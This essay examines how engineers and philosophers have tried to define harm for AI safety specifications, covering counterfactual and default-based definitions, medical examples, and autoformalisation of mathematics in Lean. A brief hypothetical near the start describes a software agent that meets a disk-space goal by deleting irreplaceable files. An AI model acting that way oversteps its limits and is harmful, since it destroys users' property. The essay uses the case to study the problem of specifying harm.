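Some harms seem close to natural facts. Doctors can discover that a substance causes cancer without changing the meaning of "harm". But even the concept of death has open texture. When ventilators made it possible to keep a heart beating after the brain had died, lawmakers had to decide whether a stopped heart or a dead brain counted as death. Other harms depend on law or custom, as theft depends on who owns what.

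Engineers already use an explication of harm. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes a common definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. International standards for electronic systems and cars rely on a similar concept. Harm to health has mostly meant death, physical injury and severe psychological damage. Much like "good character", the word "unacceptable" calls for judgment, since it has no universal standard and people in each industry have to decide what risk to accept.

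This definition suited machines whose possible effects were limited. Fearnley and Habli argue that people discussing AI now use "safety" much more broadly. They cite a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit that included bias and labour market disruption under safety, and other groups that use the word mainly to mean preventing human extinction. Researchers have also proposed testing chatbots for their effects on users' emotional wellbeing. After the summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

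Fearnley and Habli call this *concept creep*, a term that the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. Haslam's examples included abuse, trauma and prejudice. In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone less powerful. The concept later spread "vertically" to milder acts, such as unintentional or one-off ones, and "horizontally" to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work or abusing someone online.

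The evidence about AI safety is weaker than the evidence about bullying. Fearnley and Habli compare the engineers' definition with statements by governments, campaigners and researchers in other fields, many of whom may never have used it. Some of the difference could therefore be disagreement between groups rather than change over time. But such disagreement is at least as awkward as drift for someone writing a specification, because the groups want different things from the definition and no institution has the authority to settle what "harm" means.

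Whether the widening is a mistake depends on the case. It can help people recognise suffering they used to overlook, or it can make serious abuse seem trivial by grouping it with everyday unpleasantness. Online bullying was new, so nobody in the 1970s could have had an opinion about it. Engineers who had built the 1970s definition of bullying into a safety specification could have proved that a system never bullied anyone, even if it organised the shunning of an office worker. To correct that, people would need to be able to change the specification of a system already in use, as Parliament can amend an Act.

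## Formal definitions of harm and their counterexamples

Computer scientists who build programs that act on people's behalf have tried to formalise harm without agreement about what it is. In *The First Law of Robotics*, the symbolic AI researchers Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to formalise the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They imagined telling a software agent to bring disk use below 90%. The agent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

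### Protected conditions in a planner

Weld and Etzioni worked with a *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. They gave it two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that no action may make false. For the files, it would be:

```
dont-disturb( WrittenToTape(f) ∨ File(f) )
```

Anything that is a file at the start must remain one unless there is a copy on tape. The general definition compares W₀, a description of the world at the start, with Wⱼ, a description of it after the jth action. For a condition C, every step j and every way θ of replacing C's variables with particular things:

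```
if W₀ implies Cθ, then Wⱼ implies Cθ
```

The agent must therefore preserve what was true when it received the command, but it doesn't have to repair anything. If a user wants all their files hidden from others and one file is already visible, the agent can leave it visible.

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks the action's effects against every constraint. Deleting paper.tex would violate the constraint above if the file isn't on tape. The planner can copy the file to tape, or it can refuse the action and look for another plan. Two other options don't apply here. The planner could ignore the problem if the file had already been missing at the start, but the file exists. If deletion happened only under some condition, the planner could make sure that the condition was false, but deletion is unconditional. If every plan violates a constraint, the agent disobeys the order.

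A "restore" constraint is weaker than a "dont-disturb" constraint, which overrides the user's goal. The agent may violate a "restore" constraint temporarily if it restores the original condition by the end, as when it uncompresses a file to print it and then compresses it again. If the agent can't both achieve the user's goal and satisfy a "restore" constraint, the goal takes priority.

These constraints can't contradict each other, because they only forbid changes. If one protects P wherever it is true and another protects "not P" wherever that is true, the agent has to leave P unchanged. Weld and Etzioni wrote this example as a single constraint on "P and not P". Under their definition, that constraint forbids nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start. The mistake is harmless, but it shows that people can misapply even a one-line definition.

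They left it to people to decide which conditions to protect. The planner treats deleting a file as harmful only because someone entered a constraint about files. It also works only if its description of the world is complete and correct, and if nothing changes except through the agent's own actions. Each action's description has to list all its effects, so a description of moving a cup must also state that a spoon in the cup moves with it.

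Weld and Etzioni themselves pointed out several gaps in their constraints. An agent has to break some eggs to make an omelette, but the constraints don't limit how many. They suggested extending the constraints to cover harm that other people are about to cause, but worried that the agent might then spend all its time looking for danger instead of doing useful work. They also considered having an agent prove that each action was harmless before performing it, which they called elegant but computationally intractable.

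Their definition compares outcomes with the state of things at the start of the plan. If only the agent changes anything, that is the same as comparing them with what would have happened without the agent. But if a patient is already getting worse and a doctor slows the decline, the patient can end up worse off than at the start even though the doctor has not harmed them.

### Worse off than otherwise

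Many philosophers therefore compare what happened with what would have happened instead. By the *counterfactual comparative account*, an action harms someone if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Writing U for how well off the person is:

```
a harms the person  ↔  U(what happened) < U(what would have happened without a)
```

In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson call this the most widely accepted definition of harm. The philosopher Ben Bradley thought two kinds of counterexample were especially serious.

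One kind of counterexample is *preemption*, in which an event causes damage that something else was about to cause anyway. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. The heart attack left him no worse off than he would have been without it, so by the formula it did not harm him.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a military version. A drone must decide whether to bomb a camp that may belong to rebels who are about to massacre refugees in a nearby camp. It bombs the refugees by mistake. They would all have died in the massacre, so the bombing again counts as harmless under the formula. An AI system could be proven safe under this definition and still kill people, as long as something else was certain to kill them moments later.

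In the other kind of counterexample, someone fails to give a benefit. Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept them, so Batman harmed him according to the formula. Anyone who keeps their money would likewise harm all the people they might have given it to.

The account misses real harms in cases of preemption and counts things that aren't harms in cases like the golf clubs, so making it uniformly stricter or looser can't fix both problems. Bradley concluded that the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with clearer ones, much as Carnap recommended for inexact concepts.

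### Comparison with a default action

Richens and colleagues kept the counterfactual comparison but made its baseline adjustable. They start from a *structural causal model*, a set of variables with an equation that computes each one from its direct causes. Background variables represent whatever the equations don't explain, such as a patient's genes. To work out what would have happened under a different action, they keep the background variables fixed, substitute the new action and recalculate everything that depends on it.

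The harm of action a, in context x and with outcome y, is measured against a default action ā:

```
h(a, x, y) = Σ  P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{ 0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y) }
             y*
```

The sum covers every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. P is the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened, and U is its value to the person. The "max" discards outcomes in which the person would have been no better off. A matching formula for benefit counts the outcomes in which they would have been worse off.

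Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but the researchers say doctors prefer treatment 1.

In their model, three traits vary independently across patients. Half of patients are robust (they would recover without treatment), 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Survival is worth 1 and death 0. With no treatment as the default, expected harm is the probability that a patient dies but would have lived untreated.

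Treatment 1 causes zero harm because the patients who die after it are resistant and not robust, so they would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills every allergic patient, and half of them are robust and would have survived without it, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. But its benefit is larger, at 0.4 compared with 0.3 for treatment 1.

Benefit minus harm always equals the change in expected utility, here 0.3 for both treatments. A program that maximises survival therefore ranks them equally. Richens and colleagues instead subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how strongly someone wants to avoid causing harm. With any positive λ, treatment 1 scores higher.

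### Why actual outcomes are not enough

Scoring a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1 could produce the same preference more simply, but Richens and colleagues prove that no such scoring method is reliable. Their proof covers any objective that depends only on the context, the action and the actual outcome. If the user's preferences depend on outcomes in a fairly weak sense, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make that objective favour needlessly harmful actions, meaning that another action would give at least as much expected utility with less harm.

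Suppose the treatments are swapped in another population, so that treatment 1 causes the allergic reactions and treatment 2 has no effect on the patients it fails to cure. Both survival rates are still 80%, so a program that scores only treatments and survival gets the same statistics. It keeps choosing treatment 1, which is now the harmful one, even after retraining on new data of the same kind.

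The example is more persuasive than it should be because the program records only whether patients live. A doctor could see that someone had died of an allergic reaction, and a program that penalised those deaths would handle the swap. The theorem still applies to richer records, because some other change would make the new objective fail. But it doesn't show how likely such a change is, and it relies on the counterfactual definition of harm, which some statisticians reject.

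Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials. They calculated that, compared with the dose that gave the largest average improvement, a lower dose would reduce expected harm by 90% and the improvement by only 2%, but they did not observe this in patients. The formula is practical here because "no drug" is an obvious default and the trials measured symptoms on a numerical scale.

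### Choosing the default and the path

Comparing outcomes against a default action resolves the case of the golf clubs. If Batman has no obligation to give the clubs away, the default is to keep them. He keeps them, so the actual outcome is the same as the default outcome and there is no harm. If a shop assistant withholds clubs that a customer has paid for, the default is to hand them over, so withholding them is harmful.

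Cases of preemption require a second version of the formula, which measures harm along selected causal paths. In an example from an appendix to *Counterfactual harm*, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. To block the path from Alice's action to Eve's, the calculation keeps Eve's behaviour as it actually was, so Eve steals nothing even if Alice doesn't steal the clubs. Bob would then have kept his clubs if Alice hadn't stolen them, so Alice harmed him.

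But someone has to choose which paths to block. The same appendix compares two cases:

- Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2.
- Alice shoots Bob dead, painlessly, because she has no other way to stop Eve from torturing him to death.

Richens and colleagues judge that Alice harmed Bob in the theft but not in the shooting, although they describe both cases with the same equations and numerical utilities. They get different verdicts by blocking the path through Eve for the theft and leaving it open for the shooting.

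They reply that "did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous, because her action had both a direct effect and a total effect, and the formula can calculate either. That is reasonable for someone analysing a case, but an engineer writing a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects of an AI system are acceptable, would have to decide in advance which one to limit in each kind of situation.

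### Comparison with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues let people set a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Their model also contains variables and equations, together with an outcome O, a utility u for each outcome and a default utility d. An action x that leads to outcome o harms a person if two conditions hold:

```
H1.  u(o) < d
H2.  x, rather than some alternative x′, caused o rather than an outcome o′,
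     and u(o) < u(o′)
```

They take the meaning of "caused" from Joseph Halpern's work on causation. Roughly, x caused o if switching from x to x′ would have changed the outcome with some set of other variables held at their actual values. The set may be empty, which gives the ordinary test of what would have happened otherwise.

Batman's death shows what the extra freedom achieves. In their model, H means that he has a heart attack and C that the cannonball hits him:

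```
S = H             his heart stops if he has a heart attack
K = C ∧ ¬S        the cannonball kills him if his heart is still beating
D = S ∨ K         he dies if either of these happens
```

In fact, both H and C are true, so S is true, K is false and he dies. If we only remove the heart attack, K becomes true and he still dies. But if we also keep K false, as it actually was, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and, if the default is being alive, harmed him.

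For the golf clubs, Beckers and colleagues set the default at Robin's wellbeing without them, so H1 fails and there is no harm. They would set the default higher if Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season. They make a similar distinction for a customer who leaves no tip. The customer harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and the default is to receive one, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The equations and utilities can be the same in both places.

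The list of alternatives also affects the verdict. In another example, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car and injures its passenger, Bob. By H1 and H2, the car harmed him. What Beckers and colleagues call *strict* harm also requires that the alternative would not have been worse. If the car's only alternative was to do nothing, which would have injured Bob more seriously, there was no strict harm. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered to safety. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict.

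### The missed tumour

Beckers and colleagues also describe a program that examines brain scans. It is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have found this tumour. The family says the program harmed the patient. The hospital answers that using the program is the best policy, so one should compare the death only with outcomes possible under that policy.

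The definition doesn't settle this dispute. Beckers and colleagues treat it as a disagreement about the default, and consider it an advantage that the two sides can state exactly what they disagree about. A court could use that clarification when choosing a default. In a safety proof, the engineers would have to choose one before anyone had been hurt, and the family might never have accepted it.

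### Amounts of harm

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same researchers extended the definition to amounts. If an action caused outcome o rather than o′, its harm relative to that alternative is:

```
max( 0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o) )
```

The total harm is the largest such figure over all the alternatives. Suppose a diner owes $100 in a restaurant where the default tip is $20, and each dollar is worth 0.01 to the waiter. If the diner has only $5 and leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Leaving $5 causes no harm, because the diner could not have left more. If the diner has $30, any tip of $20 or more is harmless, although the waiter would prefer $30.

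One way to handle uncertainty is to multiply each amount of harm by its probability. Beckers and colleagues found that this sometimes disagrees with what people choose. In their example, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident per trip, and driving 20% slower halves that risk, yet most people prefer the faster car. They account for this with a function that can round very small probabilities down to zero. This may describe drivers well, but it suits a safety specification badly, because over a billion trips the extra risk it ignores would amount to about 500 deaths.

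The choice of default matters even more when harm to different people is added up. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five dying patients. They set everyone's default at their current state of health and conclude that killing the visitor harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody. But if the hospital leaves him alone, the five patients die, which is worse than their current state, and they die because the hospital didn't take his organs. By H1 and H2, the hospital harmed all five. The definition gives the intended answer only if each patient's default is to die of their illness.

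### One disease, several answers

*Quantifying Harm* applies both definitions to the disease with two treatments. The table adds results for other defaults and for leaving patients untreated, which follow from the same three traits. Each figure is the percentage of patients harmed.

| Choice | Richens and colleagues, default: no treatment | Same formula, default: treatment 1 | Same formula, default: treatment 2 | Beckers and colleagues, default: being cured |
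|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 30% | 40% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 0% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues compare each choice with all the others, so treatment 1 harms any patient who dies after it but would have lived with treatment 2. One patient in five dies after treatment 1, and 80% of these are not allergic to treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including those the disease would have killed, because the treatment kills them first. Counting these cases of preemption raises the figure for treatment 2 from 10% to 20%.

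They object that if "no treatment" is the default, a hospital can avoid all harm by treating nobody. Richens and colleagues don't recommend minimising harm alone, though. With their penalty, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so treatment 2 is better unless λ exceeds 3. But in their drug study they tried values of 10 and 100, and described a relatively large λ as appropriate for medicine. If treatment 2 were the only one available, their method would leave patients untreated at either value, and 30 more in every 100 would die.

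Richens and colleagues answered with counterexamples of their own. In one, a soldier is drowning, and his officer has a duty to save him if he can. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way. But the definition of Beckers and colleagues lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't fire. If we then imagine a rescue, the soldier lives, so the officer counts as having harmed him. Richens and colleagues consider this plainly wrong, though almost the same step, holding fixed that the cannonball didn't kill Batman, gave the right answer in the Batman example.

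This problem also affects the table. Beckers and colleagues leave the 4% of patients who are resistant, allergic and not robust out of the figure for treatment 1, because these patients would die whatever the doctor did. Suppose, however, that treatment 2 clears the disease even in the patients it kills, and that the model has a separate variable for the allergic reaction. If we keep the reaction absent, as it is after treatment 1, and imagine treatment 2 instead, these patients live. Treatment 1 then harms 20% of patients, the same share as treatment 2, even though we have changed only a detail of how treatment 2 works in patients who die and the survival rates are the same as before.

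Another objection concerns harm that someone else reverses. A thief takes money from Bob's account, and a colleague who feels sorry for Bob replaces it. Bob ends up with the same amount of money he started with, so if that amount is his default, the thief did not harm him under the definition.

Beckers and colleagues also prove that testing for harm by their definition belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists consider intractable. The time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables, though nobody has proved this. But Beckers and colleagues expect practical models to be small. Richens and colleagues reply that even their own simple drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, so the definition can't be applied to it by checking every possibility.

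### What a trial can measure

Statisticians have raised the more basic difficulty that no experiment can directly show which patients would have lived if the doctor had chosen differently, because no doctor can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) explain in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that even an ideal randomised trial usually gives only upper and lower limits for counterfactual harm.

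In the disease example, a trial would show that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of patients on treatment 2 survive. Those figures are compatible with any level of harm from 0% to 20%. The harm is 0% if all the allergic patients would have died untreated, and 20% if they would all have recovered. The figure of 10% depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. A trial of treatment 1 would give the same range.

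Sarvet and Stensrud propose *interventionist harm* as an alternative. A treatment is harmful in this sense if its expected utility, given what doctors know about the patient, is lower than that of no treatment. Trials can measure this difference. They argue that the definition also fits medical ethics better, because a doctor who follows the accepted standard of care has not broken the rule against doing harm just because one patient did badly.

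However, treatment 2 counts as harmless by this test. Out of 100 patients, it kills 10 who would have lived, but it also saves 40 who would have died, so its average effect on survival is positive.

The computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl defended the counterfactual approach. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud answered that supporters of either approach will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. This follows from the rule that benefit minus harm equals the change in expected utility, if benefit and harm carry equal weight. People who give harm more weight, as many who want to "first, do no harm" do, can still reach different decisions.

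### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, constructed a case in which minimising counterfactual harm leads back to a worse option. Their invented trials compare three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet caused illness. They rank the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Choice | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
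| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to several drugs (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics make at least half of patients better off than they would be with no treatment, so a doctor might adopt them as the new standard. Weak antibiotics make at least half of patients better off than strong antibiotics would. But between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than they would with no treatment.

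The circle appears because the comparison counts how many people are worse off and ignores how much worse off they are. The circle also depends on changing the default after each trial. As long as the default stays the same, the harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues gives each choice a single score, so it can't produce a circle. But in medicine the default does change, because doctors update the standard of care when a better treatment arrives.

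Sawant and Stensrud prefer expected utility, which always gives a consistent ranking, but they acknowledge that it requires assigning a numerical value to each outcome. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the ranking of treatments is reversed. Both scales put the outcomes in the same order, and the trials can't determine which scale is right.

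### Narrower definitions

Later work has often fixed the baseline for one setting. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with experts who use a program to help them make predictions. Its baseline is the expert deciding alone, so the program causes harm only when an expert who would have been right without it is wrong with it. A user can set an upper limit on the average harm. With this baseline, nobody has to decide what an expert is entitled to expect, and under certain assumptions existing records are enough to estimate the harm or calculate bounds on it.

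*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm for systems that make a series of decisions. It compares an action with another that does worse on average, and counts a person as harmed at a given step if they personally would have had a better outcome under the other action. It then calculates the proportion of people harmed and the average size of the loss. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm against a baseline decision using the AI system's own internal model of the world, so the calculated harm leaves out any consequence missing from that model.

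The broader definition now appears in the literature on provable safety. An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines harm much as Beckers and colleagues do, using a causal model, a default utility and an alternative that would have led to a better outcome. It calls this definition "an appealing starting point" for a safety specification. Engineers could check such a specification against a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings.

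### What people have to supply

None of these definitions gives an answer until somebody fills in several inputs:

| Definition | Inputs from outside |
|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni | The conditions to protect, a complete description of the starting state, and every effect of every action |
| Counterfactual comparative account | What would have happened otherwise, and a measure of how well off people are |
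| Richens and colleagues | A causal model with probabilities, a utility function, a default action and, in some cases, the paths to block |
| Beckers and colleagues | A causal model, the available alternatives, a utility function and a default utility |
| Sarvet and Stensrud | The probability of each outcome under each treatment, a utility function and a treatment to compare with |

Like successor state axioms, the causal model can make a dangerous action look safe if it omits something. This part of the problem is at least factual, so experiments and better data can improve the model.

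More data would not settle the choice of default. Beckers and colleagues say they have no general method for choosing it, and Richens and colleagues don't offer one for default actions either. Beckers and colleagues also note that the default should be a function that gives a suitable value for each context. For a general-purpose AI system, that function would have to encode what waiters, patients, customers and strangers may expect from each other in every situation where the system might act, which is much of what makes the everyday concept of harm hard to define.

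Beckers and colleagues can still often handle a counterexample by changing the default and keeping their conditions, which earlier definitions of everyday concepts did not allow. Fodor, for example, had to add another condition when he found a counterexample to a definition of "paint". This makes the definition of harm very adaptable, but it also makes agreement with people's judgements weak evidence for it, because they usually chose the default after they knew what answer they wanted. A fair test would have one group set the defaults and another group invent the cases.

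For a single drug or a program that assists experts, people can agree on the formula's inputs and write them down, so the formula is useful. The wider a system's range of action, the more defaults its designers must choose without an accepted standard. Open texture also means that some future cases have no standard yet, because nobody has decided what people may expect from a technology that has not been invented.

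## What language models change

People typed in nearly everything in Cyc and the theories of eggs, because no program of the time could learn it from ordinary writing. *Language models* can, by learning to predict the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing. Several of the old failures have since disappeared, but others have returned in a new form, which suggests that the methods of the time were not their only cause.

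### Trophies and suitcases

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that he hoped no program could pass by noticing which words often occur together. Each question is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the change reverses the answer. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. Levesque called these *Winograd schemas*, after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972. Cyc's ontologists had worked from similar sentences, such as the one about the horse and the barn.

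The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% of the pronouns right, not far above guessing. By 2019, a language model with extra training on similar questions answered about 90% of the original 273 questions correctly. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI suspected that the questions still contained giveaways, so they collected about 44,000 new ones and used a program to remove those that could be answered from word associations alone. On this harder set, WinoGrande, people scored 94% and the best model of 2019 scored 79%. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023.

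Levesque had developed the test with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who worked on the formal theories of containers and eggs, so it was not designed to favor neural networks. Even Chaudhri and colleagues, who now want a new store of explicit knowledge, accept that language models do very well on tasks that require knowledge of the world.

Lenat and Marcus had doubted that text could supply all of this, because people rarely write down what everyone knows. Their example was whether people believe that cats can breathe. A web search returns millions of pages on related questions but none on that one. When they asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, it got the answer wrong. It also answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

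The mistake about Romeo looks a lot like Cyc's failure to connect hunger with starvation, because both systems had the relevant facts but did not combine them. One axiom would have fixed Cyc's gap. Newer language models correctly answer questions like the one about Romeo without anyone entering an axiom about suicide, so ordinary text evidently contains much more unstated knowledge than Lenat expected.

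Researchers have to search for everyday questions that the strongest models of 2026 often get wrong, as they did for the car-wash questions. Cyc usually failed because somebody had left out a fact. In many of the car-wash failures, the model had the fact but didn't use it, which is closer to Fodor's problem of determining what is relevant.

### A blue object in Paris

A model that understands English might also write the axioms. Lenat and Marcus tried this with GPT-3, a model from 2020. They asked it to put into CycL the question of whether the listener had touched a blue object in the capital of France on 25 September 2022. GPT-3 produced a formula with a blue object, a location in Paris and a date with the right day, month and year. It ended with this line:

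```
(touched ?object ?date)
```

The formula therefore has the object touching the date, and nothing in it stands for "you". Several predicates also had the wrong name or the wrong number of arguments. The Cyc team was amazed at first glance but then found the mistakes.

Lenat and Marcus thought such drafts might still save work, since Cyc could start from both the garbled formula and the English sentence. They also suggested a way to train a language model to translate English into CycL. Cyc could already turn its own axioms into English, so it could give the model the English, ask for the CycL, and correct the result against the original axiom. Every training example would then have a correct answer, but the examples would be limited to sentences that Cyc's templates can produce, which were rather stilted.

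GPT-3's formula has balanced brackets, so a program that checks only the grammar of CycL would accept it. A stricter program, with a rule that only physical things can touch, would reject the date. But both programs would accept a translation of "every Swede has a mother" with the quantifiers in the wrong order, because its grammar and types are correct, even though it falsely makes one woman the mother of all Swedes. No check on the formula alone can find this error, because the formula is a correct translation of a different sentence.

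Omissions are at least as hard to catch, because reading a set of axioms doesn't reveal whether one is missing. They made up almost half of the rule errors in Ishay and Lee's river-crossing test, though newer models leave out fewer rules.

### Fifteen thousand pages in 24 days

Automatic translation into formal language, or *autoformalization*, has advanced furthest in mathematics. Davis (2018), in *Proof Verification Technology and Elementary Physics*, explains why mathematics is well suited to it. Practically every mathematical concept has a definition in terms of sets, and practically every accepted proof can be written as a series of steps in first-order logic, which a simple program can check without understanding them.

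Davis thought labour would limit how much could be formalised. Fifteen mathematicians had taken six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, a small part of the classification of finite simple groups. He wrote that formalising the whole classification would presumably need "truly impossible amounts of expert labor."

A *group* is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the ones that don't break down into smaller factors. The classification lists every finite simple group: eighteen infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

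Between late January and early August 2026, a team based mainly at Tsinghua University used AI agents to formalise four theorems used in the classification of finite simple groups, including Feit–Thompson. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reported on 3 September that the project, FormaTheoria, had produced more than 994,000 lines of code. Yuan Zhou, a team member, said that formalising the full classification was still very far off.

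On 26 October the company Axiom Math released a complete proof of the Enormous Theorem in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs. Axiom's staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce its 43.1 million lines, according to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026). *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's model Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

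A project that once seemed to need as much work as Cyc's 2,000 person-years may now take weeks, although lines of Lean are not comparable with Cyc's assertions. In mathematics, the labour of encoding no longer limits what people can formalise.

Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem took about 100,000 lines for each page of the published proof, while the classification took fewer than 3,000. Much of the difference probably comes from the large body of earlier theory that the 129-page Fermat proof relies on, which the agents also had to formalise. Everyday writing also relies on background knowledge, but most of that knowledge, such as what a reader needs to know about wet horses, has never been published, so it can't be looked up the way mathematicians look up the results a proof assumes.

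Mathematicians leave things out too. 韩 notes that they omit conditions stated earlier, expect readers to see that two definitions are equivalent, and make small slips that readers silently correct. FormaTheoria had to reconcile conflicting definitions in two classic texts. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed repair, besides many misprints and missing hypotheses. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Axiom's proof avoids this problem with a different argument.

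These gaps showed up because a proof can't be completed when a condition is missing. The agent gets stuck where the text is wrong, so someone can look there. If a definition of harm is missing a condition, it classifies some harmful actions as harmless, and no failed step shows where the mistake is.

### What the checker leaves to people

Lean could state the classification years before anyone could prove it there. van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, presented a Lean version of the statement, with definitions of the groups on the list. To avoid having to supply proofs, the project allowed itself one extra axiom:

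```
axiom omitted {P : Prop} : P
```

This axiom makes any statement P true. It was a sensible placeholder, but it would have let Lean accept the classification theorem, its negation, and 2 + 2 = 5. The theorem's statement had the intended meaning, but Lean's acceptance was no evidence that the theorem was true.

In November 2024, a participant in a discussion preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) said that defining the 26 exceptional groups should be easy, since short descriptions of them all were known, but that proving anything about them would be much harder. The participant thought it hopeless to ask people to formalise such a long proof and recommended it as a challenge for AI, which Axiom met in just under two years.

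To rely on Axiom's theorem, a reader doesn't have to read 43 million lines, because Lean's *kernel*, the small program at its centre, has checked that every step follows. If the agents misread a lemma, the final theorem still holds, because it follows from what they actually wrote (provided they added no axiom like van Doorn's). The reader must still check the final statement and the definitions it depends on. If "simple" were defined wrongly, the kernel would accept a proof of a different theorem.

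When a proof assistant's kernel checks a mathematical proof, people have to check only a small part by eye, and that part consists of terms whose meaning mathematicians settled long ago. The definition of harm is still disputed, so a proof that uses one is open to the same dispute, however carefully the kernel checks the steps. Mathematicians who define a group differently can usually prove that their definitions agree or find exactly where they don't. But two definitions of harm put the share of patients harmed by the same treatment at 0% and 16%, and no proof can show which figure is right, because the definitions differ over what ought to count as harm.

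Mathematicians took generations to agree on some definitions, and they kept the ones that led to good theorems. Carnap's explication works the same way. But mathematicians could discard a definition that turned out badly without anyone getting hurt.

An old brain-teaser in Davis's paper lies somewhere between groups and harm. Two trains start 100 miles apart and travel towards each other at 75 and 25 miles an hour, while a bird flies back and forth between them at 150 miles an hour. The problem is to find how far the bird flies before the trains collide. They meet after an hour, so it flies 150 miles. Even with thirty years of practice, Davis needed some hours and two pages of symbols and axioms to state the problem in logic.

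Davis needed two intricate axioms to formalise "flies back and forth". Under one of them, a bird that has been at the first train and hasn't since reached the second is moving towards the second at 150 miles an hour. He also had to add the bird's starting position, which is missing from the English. He worried that a program to solve such problems might be easier to write than one to formalise them. His worry was justified, as language models now solve them directly from the English.

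Someone who translates the bird problem into formal terms can test the result. If the formal version gives 140 miles, it is wrong. Some cases of harm allow similar tests, since nobody would keep a definition that classified poisoning as harmless. But in the hard cases, people have no agreed answer to check the definition against.

Davis found a related obstacle in software. Engineers can prove that even a program as large as an operating system is free of particular kinds of bugs. Proving that it does everything it should is much harder, because someone must first state what it should do. For a complex program, that statement tends to be almost as long as the program and harder to read. Such proof works best when a task is simpler to state than to perform, as with computing a sine. Harm seems to be the opposite, since people recognise many cases at a glance but can't state the rule.

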